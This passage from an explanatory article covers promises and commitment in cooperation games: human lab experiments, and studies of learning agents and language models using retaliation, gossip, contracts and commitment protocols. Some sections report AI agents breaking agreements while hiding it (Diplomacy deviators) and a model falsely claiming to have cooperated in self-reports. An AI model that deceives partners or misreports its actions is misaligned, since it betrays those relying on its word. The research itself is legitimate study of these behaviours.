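By the same reasoning, an experiment on a social dilemma needs at least four controls alongside the real exchange. The cooperation rates below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Condition | Agent writes | Agent reads | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No message** | Nothing | Nothing | 50% |
| **Own message alone** | A message | Nothing | 58% |
| **Irrelevant text** | A message | Text unrelated to the game | 60% |
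| **Shuffled message** | A message | A message from another pair | 72% |
| **Real message** | A message | Its partner's message | 80% |

Comparing only the first and last rows would suggest that communication raised cooperation by 30 points. The rows between them show that 8 of those points came from writing a message, 2 from reading any text, 12 from reading a plausible message about the game and 8 from reading what this partner wrote. The last two effects, 20 points in total, involve responding to a message's content, and 8 of those points depend on who the partner is.

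Each control needs some care:

- **No message.** The instructions should otherwise be the same, including any advice on strategy.
- **Own message alone.** The agent should know that nobody will read its message if the aim is to isolate the act of writing. If it expects a reader, it may also feel bound by what it wrote.
- **Irrelevant text.** The label matters as much as the words, so the study should include both a plain version and one that appears to come from the partner.
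- **Shuffled message.** The substitute should come from the same round of another game, after the same recent actions. Otherwise it may clash with the history, which was enough to unsettle the models in the second follow-up.

In a repeated game, shuffling messages can also make an honest partner look like a liar, because from the second round on, the listener can compare the message it received with what its partner did. The first round therefore gives the cleanest estimate of the effect of message content, since estimates from later rounds also include the damage to trust.

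A shuffled message can also be worse than none. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that in a question-answering task, receivers running on Dream-7B (2025) answered correctly 100 per cent of the time with the correct message, 9.8 per cent with no message and 0 per cent with a mismatched one. Comparing real messages only with shuffled ones would therefore exaggerate how much communication helps.

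With language models, researchers can run all five conditions as complete games, then replay a sample of the decisions with the messages swapped. The complete games capture effects that build up over many rounds, as Granite's apparently did, and the replays show whether the latest message affected the decision. With trained agents, researchers must also shuffle the messages during training, so that the network never receives an unfamiliar kind of input.

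## What breaking a promise costs a person

An agent that cares only about points breaks a promise whenever doing so earns it more points, but people often keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found that students who had promised to share money with a stranger did so 73 per cent of the time, although nobody enforced the promise, the two never met again, and breaking it paid 4 euros more. Economists explain this by a personal downside to breaking a promise that the listed payoffs leave out, but they disagree about what causes it.

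### Disappointing someone or breaking one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, argued that guilt aversion explains why people keep promises. In their trust game, player B can send a message to player A, who then either opts out or trusts B. If A trusts B, B can keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or "roll", which pays B $10 and gives A a five-in-six chance of $12. On this account, a promise to roll leads A to expect a roll, and B keeps the promise because B knows this and would feel guilty about disappointing A. B would feel no such guilt about breaking the promise if B thought A had ignored it.

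Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, suggested that people prefer to keep their word, so breaking a promise has a cost whether or not anyone was counting on it. Vanberg points out that this cost may also feel like guilt, so this account differs from guilt aversion only in what triggers the cost.

The difference matters when designing a promise protocol. A listener can strengthen a promise by telling the speaker that she is relying on it if the speaker is motivated by her expectations, but not if the speaker is motivated by the commitment itself.

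Charness and Dufwenberg found that players who thought their partner expected them to roll were more likely to roll, and that messages increased both this belief and the rate of rolling. But either account predicts this, because every promise creates both a commitment and an expectation. A player who already intends to roll may also assume that the partner expects it, in which case the decision causes the belief rather than the other way around.

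### Vanberg's partner switch

To separate the two, Vanberg needed people who faced the same expectation but had not created it themselves. Each round of his experiment went as follows:

1. Students chatted in pairs, sending two short messages each. Neither knew yet who would decide about the money, and 79 per cent promised to roll if chosen.
2. The computer picked one member of each pair as the decider.
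3. In half of the pairs, it replaced the decider's partner with someone from another pair. Deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, which they did 96 per cent of the time. The partners didn't know whether they had been switched.
4. The decider chose to roll or not, for the same amounts as in the trust game but in euros.
5. Partners guessed what the decider would do, and deciders guessed that guess.

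Someone who has received a promise expects the same thing whether or not the computer has secretly switched the decider. A decider who dislikes disappointing people should therefore roll as often for a new partner who has received a promise as for the original one, while a decider who dislikes breaking her own word should roll more often for the original partner.

The table gives the share of deciders who rolled. The numbers in brackets show, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly they thought their partner expected them to roll.

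| | Original partner | New partner, promised a roll by someone else | New partner, promised nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decider had promised** | 73% (0.80) | 54% (0.76) | 52% (0.62) |
| **Decider had not promised** | 52% (0.60) | 54% (0.70) | 56% (0.58) |

Deciders who had promised to roll did so 19 percentage points more often for the person they had promised than for a new partner, although they thought the new partner expected a roll almost as much. The test statistic implies that this gap appeared in all six sessions. When a new partner had received a promise from someone else, deciders thought that partner was more likely to expect a roll, but how often they rolled barely changed. Vanberg concluded that people value keeping their promises for its own sake.

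### Two replies

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, objected that the switch also breaks the link between the promise and the expectation. A decider may feel responsible only for expectations she raised herself. They therefore kept each pair together and randomly varied the expectation.

In one version of the trust game, a random device determined whether the decider could pay anything. The chance was five in six with a reliable device and one in six with an unreliable one. Both players learned which device applied only after the decider had made any promise and the partner had decided to trust. Deciders then said how much they would pay under each device if they could. The promise was the same in both cases, but the partner had much less reason to expect payment with the unreliable device.

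Deciders who had promised gave their partners an average of $7.08 under the reliable device and $6.48 under the unreliable one, a highly significant difference. Without a promise, the differences were smaller and not significant, so Ederer and Stremitzer suggest that expectations matter only when a promise supports them. The evidence that a promise is necessary is weaker, because the effect after a promise was significantly larger than the effect after no message, but not significantly larger than the effect after a message without a promise.

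The effect was also small. By the deciders' estimates, partners expected about $7.18 under the reliable device and $1.28 under the unreliable one. This $5.90 drop in expectations lowered payments by only 60 cents. Someone who gave solely to avoid falling short of an expected $1.28 would not have given $6.48. Avoiding a partner's disappointment therefore seems to be a real but small motive, at least when the disappointment is about money and not the breach itself. *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) likewise includes a sense of duty that doesn't depend on the other person's expectations among the motives for keeping a promise.

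The other reply used Vanberg's own method. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, applied the switch to the original trust game, in which only one player sends a message. With 226 students in Rome, they got the opposite result:

| | Original partner | New partner, promised a roll by someone else | New partner, promised nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decider had promised** | 74% | 70% | 59% |
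| **Decider had not promised** | 29% | 31% | 39% |

People who had made a promise rolled about as often for a stranger who had received someone else's promise as for the person they had promised. They rolled less often for a stranger who had been promised nothing, which fits the expectation account. But the sample is small, and a rough 95 per cent interval for the 4-point gap between 74 and 70 runs from −7 to +15, so the data don't rule out a moderate aversion to breaking one's own promise.

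Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the two experiments measured different things. Vanberg's students chatted before they knew which of them would decide, so many pairs in effect agreed that each would roll if chosen. People may feel bound by an agreement in a way they don't by a one-sided promise. The same researchers' earlier study with Francesco Passarelli, in 2019, stayed close to Vanberg's game but varied the chance of a switch, and its results again favoured commitment. Their explanation of the difference is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the two experiments also took place in different countries. Vanberg's setting is the closer match for repeated dilemmas, in which both sides usually promise something.

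### Writing the cost into the payoff

Both accounts can be written as a subtraction. In the commitment version, a person acts to maximise

money earned − λ × (distance between promise and act),

where λ is a personal weight. In the expectation version, the distance runs from what the partner is thought to expect to what the partner gets.

Suppose a player of the prisoner's dilemma used earlier has promised to cooperate, and defecting counts as a distance of 1. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 37 − λ and cooperating earns 30, so the player keeps the promise if λ is at least 7. If the partner defects, defecting earns 17 − λ and cooperating earns 0, so λ has to be at least 17 for the player to keep the promise.

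In a repeated game, a player who breaks a promise loses λ points as well as future cooperation. With λ = 3, breaking a promise to cooperate for as long as the partner does gains the player 4 points immediately instead of 7. Grim trigger then sustains cooperation at discount factors of 4/17 (about 0.24) or higher, down from 0.35. A large enough λ also answers Aumann's objection. At δ = 0.8, a player who plans to defect gains 20 points from being believed, so a player with λ above 20 would rather say nothing than promise falsely.

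### Estimating the weight

A researcher can estimate λ by offering a person more and more money to break a promise until she accepts. Suppose she has promised to share. She then answers a list of questions, each offering one euro more than the last for breaking the promise, and the computer picks one of her answers at random and carries it out. If she turns down €6 but accepts €7, keeping the promise is worth between €6 and €7 to her.

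That figure includes ordinary generosity, so the researcher also needs to know how she would answer if she had made no promise. If in that case she would share at a temptation of €4 but not €5, the promise itself accounts for between €1 and €3 of the figure.

Vanberg's experiment is equivalent to one question from such a list, with the amount set at €4. The 19-point gap implies that about one promiser in five would give up €4 out of generosity and the promise together, but not out of generosity alone. The gap doesn't show how much more than €4 these people would have given up, or how many of the others would have broken their promise for €5.

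When people promise an amount, the size of a breach also helps us estimate what breaking the promise costs them, but the estimate depends on how the cost grows with the distance between the promise and the action. If each unit of distance costs the same, a person either keeps the promise in full or breaks it as far as possible. If the cost is λ/2 times the squared distance, small breaches cost very little and people break promises partway. In Goeschl and Soldà's pledge game, each extra token gained the taker 5 cents. Under the squared cost, someone who took 2 tokens more than pledged in the final round, when the choice could no longer affect later rounds, would have a λ of 2.5 cents. Someone who took 4 more would have a λ of 1.25 cents.

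If the cost of breaking a promise rises with the square of the gap between the promised and actual numbers, nobody tempted to deviate would choose exactly the promised number. If many people do, they probably also face a fixed cost for any breach, however small. A study should therefore publish the whole distribution of gaps, not only the average.

Ederer and Stremitzer fitted the expectation version with a squared cost and a separate term for altruism. They could do this for the 104 people who had decided both with and without having promised. Just under half showed no guilt about disappointing expectations, about a quarter gave everything they thought the partner expected, and the rest fell in between, so an average weight would describe few of them. The estimates come from comparing rounds in which a person chose to promise with rounds in which the same person didn't, and those rounds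 may have differed in other ways.

### When a higher cost stops helping

The more a person loses by breaking a promise, the more reliable any given promise is, but a larger loss can also make people unwilling to promise. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma decide simultaneously whether to say "I will cooperate", see each other's decision and then play once.

When breaking a promise deducts λ = 10 points, a player who has promised does best to cooperate with a partner who also promised and cooperates, earning 30 points instead of 27. If one player stays silent, the partner will defect despite having promised, so the silent player loses the benefit of mutual cooperation. When both promise and cooperate, therefore, neither gains by doing otherwise. With λ = 20, a player who promises will cooperate whatever the partner does. A player who expects the other to promise then does best to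 stay silent and defect, which earns 37 points. The players now face the dilemma when choosing whether to promise, and neither does. A conditional promise, such as "if you promise too", would avoid this problem.

Heller and Sturrock (2020), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, prove a similar result for a partnership. Two partners each promise an effort between 0 and 1, see both promises and then choose their efforts. Each earns the product of the two efforts minus c/2 times the square of their own, and loses a further λ/2 times the squared gap between their promise and their effort. For c between 1 and 2, both do well if both work hard, but each would like to work slightly less than the other. Without the penalty for breaking promises, this drives effort to zero.

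Working through their equations for c = 1.1, with the same λ for both partners, gives these outcomes:

| λ | Each promises | Each delivers | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 1 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| **7** | 1 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| **10** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Promises work when λ is between about 0.03 and 7.8. A partner with a very low λ will undercut any promise, which makes promises worthless. If λ is very high, the partner can't respond to someone else's promise by working harder, so promising a lot to persuade them is pointless. Raising the cost of effort to c = 1.2 narrows the range to between 0.18 and 2.4, and from c = 1.25 upward promises don't work at any λ.

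Heller and Sturrock also show that if people copy whoever earns more, a whole population can settle only on the weight at the top of the range. They offer this as a reason people's aversion to breaking promises is moderate. The theory assumes that partners know each other's λ exactly, which may be true of old colleagues but not of strangers in a laboratory.

### Excuses and other people's losses

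A fixed λ is a simplification, because the same person may mind breaking the same promise less in other circumstances. Grubiak (2025), in *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, tested what happens when nobody can tell who broke a promise. Pairs of students in England could exchange ready-made promises to do their best to share money equally, with £6 for each. Each student then had to finish a counting task before they could choose between that split and keeping £10 while their partner got nothing. If a student did not finish in time, the computer chose at random.

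In one condition, everyone had plenty of time, so a selfish outcome was plainly the person's own choice. In the other, the task could end at any moment, so a selfish person could blame the computer. The students learned which condition applied only after they had exchanged promises.

Among pairs who had promised each other the even split, 24 per cent of people broke their promise when they had no excuse and 51 per cent did when they had one. The groups had only 33 and 45 people, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 6 to 48 percentage points. Where students could not make promises, about a fifth chose the even split with or without an excuse, so the excuse seems to have weakened promises rather than generosity in general. Perhaps a quarter of the promisers, then, would forgo the £4 they could gain by breaking their promise only if their partner could see what they had done.

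Nearly half of those who had made a promise kept it even with an excuse available. Grubiak found no sign that people stalled on the task in the hope of losing the choice, as some should have if they were keeping their promises reluctantly, to preserve their opinion of themselves.

Vanberg's deciders could also hide a refusal, since a partner who received nothing could not tell it from a bad roll. Noisy signals in a repeated dilemma can hide a defection in the same way. The noise in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment may therefore have made promises easier to break as well as harder to check, although their design can't separate the two effects.

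People's reluctance to break a promise also appears to depend on what the other person stands to lose. Sengupta and Vanberg (2023), whose work Grubiak cites, varied how much the first player in a trust game gave up by trusting. When the first player had given up more, the second player kept more promises. The second player seems reluctant to make the first regret having trusted, which is different from being reluctant to give them less than they hoped to receive.

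People may mind breaking a promise less when they act as part of a group. *Teams promise but do not deliver* (Nielsen and colleagues, 2019), which Di Bartolomeo and colleagues mention, compares individuals with two-person teams. Shared responsibility might serve as an excuse here too. It is still unclear whether people mind at all when they break a promise to a machine, because Anwar and Georgalos's figures for play against GPT-5.2 mostly describe the model's own promises.

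### Required, voluntary and paid promises

In the working paper *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026) asked whether the way a promise comes about changes how well people keep it. About 3,000 Americans played an online game in chains of five. Each player in turn could either pass or take, which ended the game. The first player earned 10 points for taking, the second 20, and so on up to 50 for the fifth, while the others got 5 each. If all five passed, each earned 30.

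Before choosing, every player except the first could tell the player before them what they would do. Some had to promise either to pass or to take, some could also stay silent, and some could either stay silent or pay 5 points to promise.

| | Promised to pass | Kept that promise | Passed after staying silent | All players who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | – | – | – | 61% |
| **Promise required** | 81% | 78% | – | 69% |
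| **Promise optional** | 60% | 81% | 39% | 64% |
| **Promise optional, with a fee** | 27% | 82% | 52% | 60% |

Charging a fee for promises more than halved the number of promises to pass but hardly changed how often people kept them. Many of the people the fee deterred from promising cooperated anyway. Only required promises raised cooperation significantly above the level without messages.

Only the fourth and fifth players have to give up money to keep their promises when everyone else passes. The second earns more from a completed chain than from taking, and the third earns the same either way. The counts also suggest that the promise-keeping rates leave out one of the four positions. If that is the fifth player, who faces the largest temptation, the rates may be too high.

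### Who makes promises

Promisers cooperate more than other people in most of these experiments, but part of the difference existed before they promised. In Rome, 74 per cent of promisers rolled for their original partner, compared with 29 per cent of those who had not promised. With a new partner whom nobody had promised anything, the figures were 59 and 39 per cent. That 20-point gap probably reflects the kind of person who promises, so attributing the whole 45-point gap with original partners to promising would considerably overstate its effect.

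In Vanberg's experiment, by contrast, promisers and non-promisers treated new partners almost identically. This may be because promises were so common that the people who made them were not a special group. Nearly four in five of his students' messages contained a promise, compared with 47 per cent in Rome.

His main comparison avoids the problem in any case. It compares promisers who kept their partner with promisers who lost theirs by chance, so both groups contain the same kinds of people. Comparing people who chose to promise with those who didn't would not ensure this, however many background variables the researcher controlled for.

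Requiring promises is another way to separate the effect of promising from selection. If the people who promised voluntarily in the experiment by Casal and colleagues would have behaved the same under the requirement, the published counts imply that people who preferred to stay silent passed about 55 per cent of the time when they had to promise something, compared with 39 per cent when they could say nothing. This rough estimate suggests that a promise can change the behaviour of someone who would not have volunteered it.

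### Agreements with and without sanctions

The personal consequences of breaking a promise may not be enough to make people keep it when the temptation recurs every round. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied groups that repeatedly drew on a shared resource, much as fishing crews share a fishery. Each person gained by taking more, but heavy use reduced the return for everyone. Some groups could talk, some could pay to fine one another, and some could do both.

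Groups that could talk but not fine each other earned substantially more, especially when they could talk repeatedly, although nothing enforced their agreements. Groups that could fine but not talk benefited little, because the cost of fining used up most of what they gained. Groups that discussed the problem and chose to adopt fines did best, and they rarely had to fine anyone.

Vanberg cites this work among the evidence that promises create an emotional commitment based on a norm of keeping one's word. The work can't establish that by itself, because the groups also had an incentive to maintain cooperation in future rounds. The groups that chose fines may have succeeded partly because groups that can agree on a penalty are already more cooperative. Assigning the same penalty to groups at random, after they have talked, would show how much the penalty itself improves cooperation.

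## Penalties, retaliation and binding commitments among learning agents

Many people dislike breaking a promise, but an agent trained only on its payoffs has no such reluctance. It will keep its word only if something outside it lowers the payoff from breaking a promise. Other players can retaliate, warn third parties or claim compensation, or the environment itself can carry out the agreement.

### How large a fine has to be

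Suppose both players in the standard prisoner's dilemma have promised to cooperate, and a referee takes f points from anyone who defects.

| | Partner keeps its promise | Partner breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Player keeps its promise** | 30 | 0 |
| **Player breaks its promise** | 37 − f | 17 − f |

The fine changes the payoffs in the same way as a personal cost of breaking a promise, so the same two thresholds apply. Mutual promise-keeping is an equilibrium if the fine is above 7, and if it is above 17, a player does best to keep its promise whatever the other does.

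When the fine f is between 7 and 17, mutual promise-keeping and mutual promise-breaking are both equilibria. With a fine of 10, two players earn 30 each if both keep their promises and 7 each if both break them, but neither promise-breaker gains by changing alone. Against a partner that is equally likely to keep or break a promise, keeping earns 15 on average and breaking earns 27 − f, so breaking is better when the fine is below 12. Agents that begin training by acting more or less at random will therefore earn more at first by breaking promises if the fine is 8 or 10, and they may never reach the better equilibrium.

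Mistakes by the referee raise all these thresholds for the fine f. If the referee judges correctly nine times in ten, a player who breaks a promise loses 0.9f on average and one who keeps it loses 0.1f. Only the difference of 0.8f deters promise-breaking, so the thresholds of 7 and 17 rise to 8.75 and 21.25. With a fine of 21.25, two honest players each lose about 2 points per round to wrongful fines.

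A heavy fine can also put players off promising at all, just as a strong personal aversion to breaking promises can.

### Retaliation in Diplomacy

In a repeated game without a referee, the simplest penalty is retaliation by the other players. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied retaliation in Diplomacy among agents that exchanged formal proposals rather than sentences. They took agents trained with reinforcement learning to play without communicating, and added a negotiation procedure without changing the trained networks.

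The agents negotiated in pairs, under one of two protocols. In the simpler one, two agents could agree not to attack each other for a turn, and the agreement took effect only if both proposed it. In the other, each agent could propose exact orders for itself and another player, then choose one of the proposed deals, which took effect only if both sides chose it.

The agents judged a deal by simulating the next turn with and without it and estimating how each side's chance of winning would change. They used the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. For example, a deal that raises the two sides' chances by 4 and 2 percentage points scores 8, while one that raises both by 3 scores 9, so the agents would prefer the more even deal.

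When agreements were binding, agents that negotiated exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. Agents that negotiated peace agreements had a smaller advantage of up to 56 per cent. The advantage grew with the number of negotiating agents.

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents, called deviators, agree to a deal and break it. Even deviators that followed simple rules won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements. Next, the researchers made the honest agents inclined to retaliate against anyone who broke an agreement, which sharply reduced the deviators' advantage. When most agents in a game retaliated, simple deviators won less often than agents that kept their agreements.

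A deviator optimised to play against retaliating agents did best by breaking agreements very rarely, and it still kept a slight advantage. Because retaliation kept its break rate low, an observer who saw only that rate could mistake it for an honest agent, but it would presumably break more agreements if the others stopped retaliating.

Learning agents might well stop retaliating, because retaliation also harms the agent that carries it out. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of retaliating agents was not completely stable under learning. The researchers had built in the inclination to retaliate, so the experiment shows that retaliation can deter agents from breaking agreements, but not that agents would learn to retaliate by themselves.

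### Reputation and gossip

Retaliation deters little if the injured player never meets the offender again, unless other players hear about the offence. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would punish an agent based on what others said about it.

In each round of the main game, one agent in a pair could give up 1 point so that the other received 5. Each agent then switched roles and met a new partner, and no pair met twice. Without information about strangers, giving never benefits the donor. But if each recipient tells everyone what the donor did, and agents help only those with a good record, a donor that gives up 1 point can expect 5 in the next round, when it is the recipient. With a discount factor δ, giving is worthwhile if 5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2.

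Zhu and colleagues told the agents that the game had no fixed end and set δ at 0.99. After each donor's decision, the recipient could publish a comment ranging from praise to harsh criticism. In another version, the recipient could publish only a 0 or a 1. Some groups knew that everyone would read 1 as approval and 0 as a warning, while others were given no shared meaning for the numbers. The table shows how often donors gave.

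| Model | No gossip | Comments in words | 0 or 1, no convention | 0 or 1, shared convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning** (August 2025) | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning** (August 2025) | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% |
| **o4-mini** (April 2025) | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| **GPT-4o mini** (July 2024) | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** (April 2025) | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% |
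| **Kimi K2** (July 2025) | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% |
| **Qwen3-235B** (2025) | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** (July 2025) | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% |
| *Average* | *6%* | *86%* | *43%* | *77%* |

The makers of these models have since released newer ones, which the study did not cover.

Gossip in words raised cooperation for every model. A single digit had much of the same effect when the agents shared a convention for its meaning, but without one the results varied widely. GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated either way, whereas o4-mini's cooperation rate fell from 99 per cent with a convention to 20 per cent without one. In one published example without a convention, an o4-mini donor reasoned that nobody could interpret the signals, so it defected. The recipient, also o4-mini, then sent a 0 to mark the defection. The agents would have used the digit in the obvious way, but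 the donor could not count on that.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a binary signal cannot replace open-ended gossip, but their data support this only weakly where a convention exists. In four of the eight rows, cooperation is at least as high with the binary signal as with gossip, and the average difference of 9 points is only about one and a half times its standard error. Each figure comes from just five runs, and judging by the scores, each agent had only four chances to give per run. The stronger result is that agents need to know how others will read a signal.

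Reputation also depends on who supplies the information. When a further experiment let donors publish their own account of their actions alongside the recipient's comment, average cooperation fell from 86 to 58 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick's cooperation dropped from 94 to 15 per cent, and it told the truth in 15 per cent of rounds, as it would if it always claimed to have cooperated. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 always donated and always told the truth. The researchers describe the system as robust to false reports, which fits the best models but not the three whose cooperation collapsed.

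Deliberate slander did less harm. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than these two.

Several models gave more when the future mattered more, as theory predicts. At a discount factor of 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 never gave and o4-mini gave 1 per cent of the time. At 0.5, they gave 80 and 97 per cent of the time, respectively. GPT-4o mini always gave at both values, so its cooperation is poor evidence that the threat to its reputation kept it giving.

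No agent in these games promised anything. The experiments measure how much a bad reputation hurts an agent that defects, and a group might judge defection more harshly if the defector had promised to cooperate.

### Payments between players

A fine can go to the injured partner instead of being removed from the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves both thresholds unchanged. A defector whose partner cooperates still gets 37 − f, so a payment above 7 removes the temptation to defect. If both players defect, their payments cancel out and each keeps 17 points. A cooperator whose partner defects receives f, so a payment above 17 makes cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does.

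In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), Haupt and colleagues let learning agents agree to binding payments. A contract changes the payoff from each outcome but leaves every agent free to choose its action. Suppose one of two players proposes that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay 20 points. Both should accept, because they can expect 30 points each with the contract and 17 without it.

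Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval* that some forms of contract rule out inefficient equilibria but can divide the gains very unequally. The proposer might add a clause that its partner must give it 12 points if both cooperate. The proposer would then earn 42 points and the partner 18, which is still 1 point more than the partner would earn by refusing.

It also matters that both sides accept the contract. If one player commits on its own to paying the other 18 points for cooperating, the other does best to cooperate, but the payer does best to defect, which earns it 19 points instead of 12. The two end up with 19 and 18 points, a total of 37 instead of the 60 they could have had. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Jackson and Wilkie that payments each player commits to on its own do not bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

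In evolutionary models of commitment by Han and colleagues, including *Evolution of commitment and level of participation in public goods games* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2017), players give up some payoff to arrange a commitment, and a player who breaks it owes compensation. Strategies that earn more spread through the population.

To see how the two amounts interact under the standard payoffs, suppose the proposer pays a set-up cost of 3, and both players defect if the partner refuses.

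- If both keep the agreement, the proposer earns 27 and the partner 30, so proposing is worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile at a set-up cost of 13, which uses up the whole gain from cooperation.
- Compensation above 7 is enough to deter a partner from accepting the agreement and then defecting.
- To be sure of at least the 17 points it would earn without an agreement, the proposer needs compensation of 20, which covers both the 17 and the set-up cost.

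Even with generous compensation, a player earns 3 points more if it waits for its partner to propose the agreement. If both wait, they get 17 points each. The set-up cost therefore creates a smaller dilemma over who proposes, which the players could resolve by splitting the cost or taking turns.

### Agreements that bind only if everyone accepts

A binding commitment can't be broken, so it needs no punishment to enforce it, but a commitment by only one player doesn't secure mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The other player still gains by defecting, so the player who committed to cooperate gets 0 when it could have had 17 by not committing. One-sided commitment does work in the stag hunt, where each player wants to match the other's choice.

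The remedy is to make each player's commitment depend on the other's. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, an earlier paper with the same lead author as the gossip study, do this with what they call a Markov commitment game. It adds two stages to every step of an ordinary game:

1. **Propose.** Each agent announces an action for itself.
2. **Accept or refuse.** Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
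3. **Act.** If every agent has accepted, the environment carries out the proposals. If any agent has refused, they all choose their actions freely.

With the standard payoffs, both players earn 30 if each proposes cooperation, accepts only if its partner has also proposed cooperation, and defects if there is no agreement. If one player proposes defection instead, its partner refuses and the player earns at most 17. A player who refuses the deal also earns at most 17. Neither player gains by deviating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Proposing cooperation is also safe, because a player is never bound to cooperate while its partner remains free to defect.

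Refusing every proposal and defecting is also an equilibrium, so the agents still have to learn to make and accept good proposals. Zhu and colleagues give each agent three policies, one for each stage, and train them with an algorithm called differentiable commitment learning. To adjust an agent's proposals, the algorithm calculates how a change in a proposal would alter the chance that the others accept it, and how their acceptance would affect the agent's own reward. Most learning algorithms instead treat other agents as part of the environment.

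Suppose the partner proposes cooperation and accepts 80 per cent of the time if the agent does too, but only 10 per cent of the time if the agent proposes to defect. Both defect if there is no deal. Proposing cooperation then earns

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 17 = 27.4,

while proposing defection earns

0.1 × 37 + 0.9 × 17 = 19.

The calculation pushes the agent towards proposing cooperation. With the partner's acceptance fixed at the average of 45 per cent, it would have given 22.9 for cooperation and 26 for defection, and wrongly pushed the agent towards proposing defection. An ordinary learner can also discover that greedy proposals fail, but only by trying them repeatedly against a partner that is changing too.

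Acceptance is a yes-or-no choice, so it provides no gradient for an algorithm to follow. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the Gumbel-Softmax method, which replaces the choice with a smooth approximation during training. Each agent has access to the others' actual policies in one version of the algorithm and estimates them in a decentralised version.

An optional term penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than with no deal. Zhu and colleagues argue that the agents remain self-interested because they can still refuse. But the term makes each agent's proposals take account of other agents' losses, so the designers have built in some of the concern for others that the agents lack.

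In the prisoner's dilemma, both versions learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, though the decentralised one fluctuated more along the way. When there was no deal, the agents defected. The comparison methods did worse:

- Agents trained independently, without any mechanism, settled on mutual defection.
- Agents that could agree to payments, trained with the algorithm of Haupt and colleagues, also settled on defection.
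- Agents that could follow a mediator trained to maximise everyone's total reward came second. When the researchers constrained the mediator to respect each agent's incentives, training settled on neither cooperation nor defection.

Payments failed more because of how contracts were searched for than because of a weakness in contracts themselves. In this version of the game, defecting always gained a player exactly 1 point, so any payment above 1 from a defector to a cooperator would have made cooperation the best choice. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a hand-picked set of contracts. Their comparison therefore shows that their method needs less preparation, but not that payments are weaker once someone has found a good contract.

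The method also worked in a 16-step game on a row of four squares. For every square an agent advanced, it gained one point per step and the other agent lost two points. Agents trained with the method learned to stay back, but the comparison methods did not produce this behavior.

In another game, no single step could benefit both agents. One choice of actions gave 2 points to the first agent and −1 to the second, another did the reverse, and the rest gave both nothing. Agents that could commit to only one step at a time therefore had no mutually beneficial agreement available. When Zhu and colleagues allowed commitments that covered several steps, the agents learned to take turns, and each averaged half a point per step. Whether agents can reach an agreement can therefore depend on how many steps a commitment covers.

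### Who contributes when everyone must agree

Zhu and colleagues also tested the method, with the extra term, in public goods games of up to ten players. They report that agents accepted more than 99 per cent of joint proposals at every group size, and conclude that the method scales well. But the total rewards are less favourable. The last three columns of the table assume that each player contributes either 0 or 1, and that the pool grows by half before the players share it equally.

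| Players | Measured total reward | Total if all contribute | Fewest contributors who all gain | Total with that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| **3** | 1.49 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **5** | 1.99 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| **10** | 3.66 | 5.0 | 7 | 3.5 |

With five players, four contributors put in 4 units in total, which grow to 6 and return 1.2 to each player. Each contributor gains 0.2 and the fifth player gains 1.2. With only three contributors, each player would get back 0.9, so contributors would lose 0.1. The measured totals are close to what a group would earn with just enough contributors for each of them to gain. The agents seem to have agreed on deals in which one of five players, or about three of ten, contributed nothing.

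Requiring everyone's acceptance therefore protects players from a deal that makes them worse off, but it does not stop some of them from free-riding. A contributor could refuse a deal that lets others free-ride, in the hope of a fairer one, but it would lose its small gain in the meantime. Training time also rose with group size, from 4 hours with two players to 32 with ten.

### Four mechanisms among language models

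*CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, April 2026) allows a more direct comparison of mechanisms because it tests several of them with the same language models in the same four games. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), GPT-5.2 (December 2025), GPT-4o (May 2024), Qwen3-30B (July 2025) and Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), which took part both with and without reasoning. The study did not cover newer models from these companies. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points and played in every combination with the others, under one of these arrangements:

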